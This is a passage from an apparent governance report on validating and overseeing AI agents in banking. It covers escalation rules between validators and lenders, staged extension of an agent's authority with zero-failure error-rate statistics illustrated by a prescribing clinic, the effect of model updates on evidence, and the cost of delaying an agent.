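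The decision to postpone was fairly easy because the bank already had a working model and the new one offered no clear gain. The FSB presents the case as an example of testing during development and does not mention the second line, so the developers may have raised the problems themselves. A second line needs more influence when an agent does better than staff on average but occasionally causes severe harm, because the lending department then has something to lose from a delay and a reasonable argument against it.

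The bank needs a rule for settling disagreements between the validator and the head of lending. The head of lending should not be able to overrule the validator. The chief risk officer can decide, and the most serious cases can go to a board committee. Whoever accepts the risk should sign for it and set an expiry date for the acceptance.

Validators can also lose influence without anyone overruling them. Suppose they report 30 serious findings in a year, and the lending department fixes 12 and postpones its deadlines for the other 18. Nobody has rejected a finding, but 18 faults remain. Once a deadline passes, the agent's authority should shrink automatically, for example to only recommending decisions, until the department fixes the fault.

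### Extending authority in stages

The validator often lacks enough evidence to approve or refuse an agent, because some of that evidence can come only from live work. The bank can give the agent a little authority at first and extend it as results come in. To see how much each stage can prove, suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

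The clinic loosens its oversight in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample after that. If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, using the zero-failure formula applied earlier to tests of controls. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. The table shows how often a system with a given error rate would reach each threshold without an error.

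| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

A clean first stage is therefore weak evidence, because a system that gets one patient in 100 wrong would produce one more than a third of the time. The second stage would expose most systems with an error rate that high, but the physician reviews prescriptions only after they have gone out.

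These limits assume that the physician notices every error, and that the count includes errors the physician corrected before a prescription went out. If physicians catch only 70% of errors, 500 cases with no recorded errors show only that the true rate is below about 0.9%. The error rate could also be much higher in small groups of patients. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of the patients are pregnant, the first 500 include about ten of them, and ten correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

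The last stage is slower at catching a decline. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20, and the error rate rises to 1%. Each weekly sample then has an 18% chance of including an error. The physician would need 15 weeks to be 95% sure of seeing one, and by then about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for acne creams from a short list. The clinic's safety depends as much on that list as on the number of cases reviewed, because the list limits the harm from any one mistake.

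A bank could use the same stages for the hardship agent. At first, employees would approve every reply. The agent might then decide requests on small loans by itself, with employees reviewing each decision the next day and later checking only a sample. The zero-error rule should apply only to severe errors, and ordinary errors should have their own limit. Even an agent with a success rate of 98.7%, which meets the threshold suggested for stability tests, would get through 500 cases without any error only about 0.1% of the time.

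Model updates limit how much the bank can learn from live work. If the supplier releases a new version every two months and the bank receives 1,000 requests a month, each version handles about 2,000 requests. Even if none of them involves a severe error, the bank can show only that the severe error rate is below about 0.15%. It could carry over some of its confidence if the old and new versions behave alike on the same tasks, but after a material change, the agent should go back at least one stage.

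### The cost of delay

A lending department may object that this review keeps a useful agent from borrowers who need it. The FSB accepts that failing to adopt AI has risks too, since it can limit an institution's ability to monitor problems such as fraud. GFMA (2026), a trade association for the financial markets, welcomed that point in its response to the consultation. It also asked that the FSB's sound practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules.

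The objection is sometimes correct. Suppose an agent would get 5% of 1,000 monthly requests wrong, while staff get 6% wrong. Delaying the agent for a three-month review then leads to 30 extra wrong outcomes for borrowers. Suppose also that one agent in five has a hidden fault that would harm 200 borrowers before anybody noticed, an average of 40 borrowers per agent. A review that catches 90% of such faults prevents 36 wrong outcomes on average, slightly more than the delay causes. A review that catches 70% prevents only 28, so borrowers would be better off without it.

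Cutting the same review to one month would reduce the number of wrong outcomes caused by waiting to ten, and even the weaker review would then be worthwhile. The second line should therefore measure how long its reviews take as well as what they find. It can save time by testing a shared platform once rather than once for every agent, and by starting its review while the developers are still building. Shadow running and staged authority also shorten the wait, because employees can use the agent's recommendations while the validator gathers the evidence for letting it act alone.
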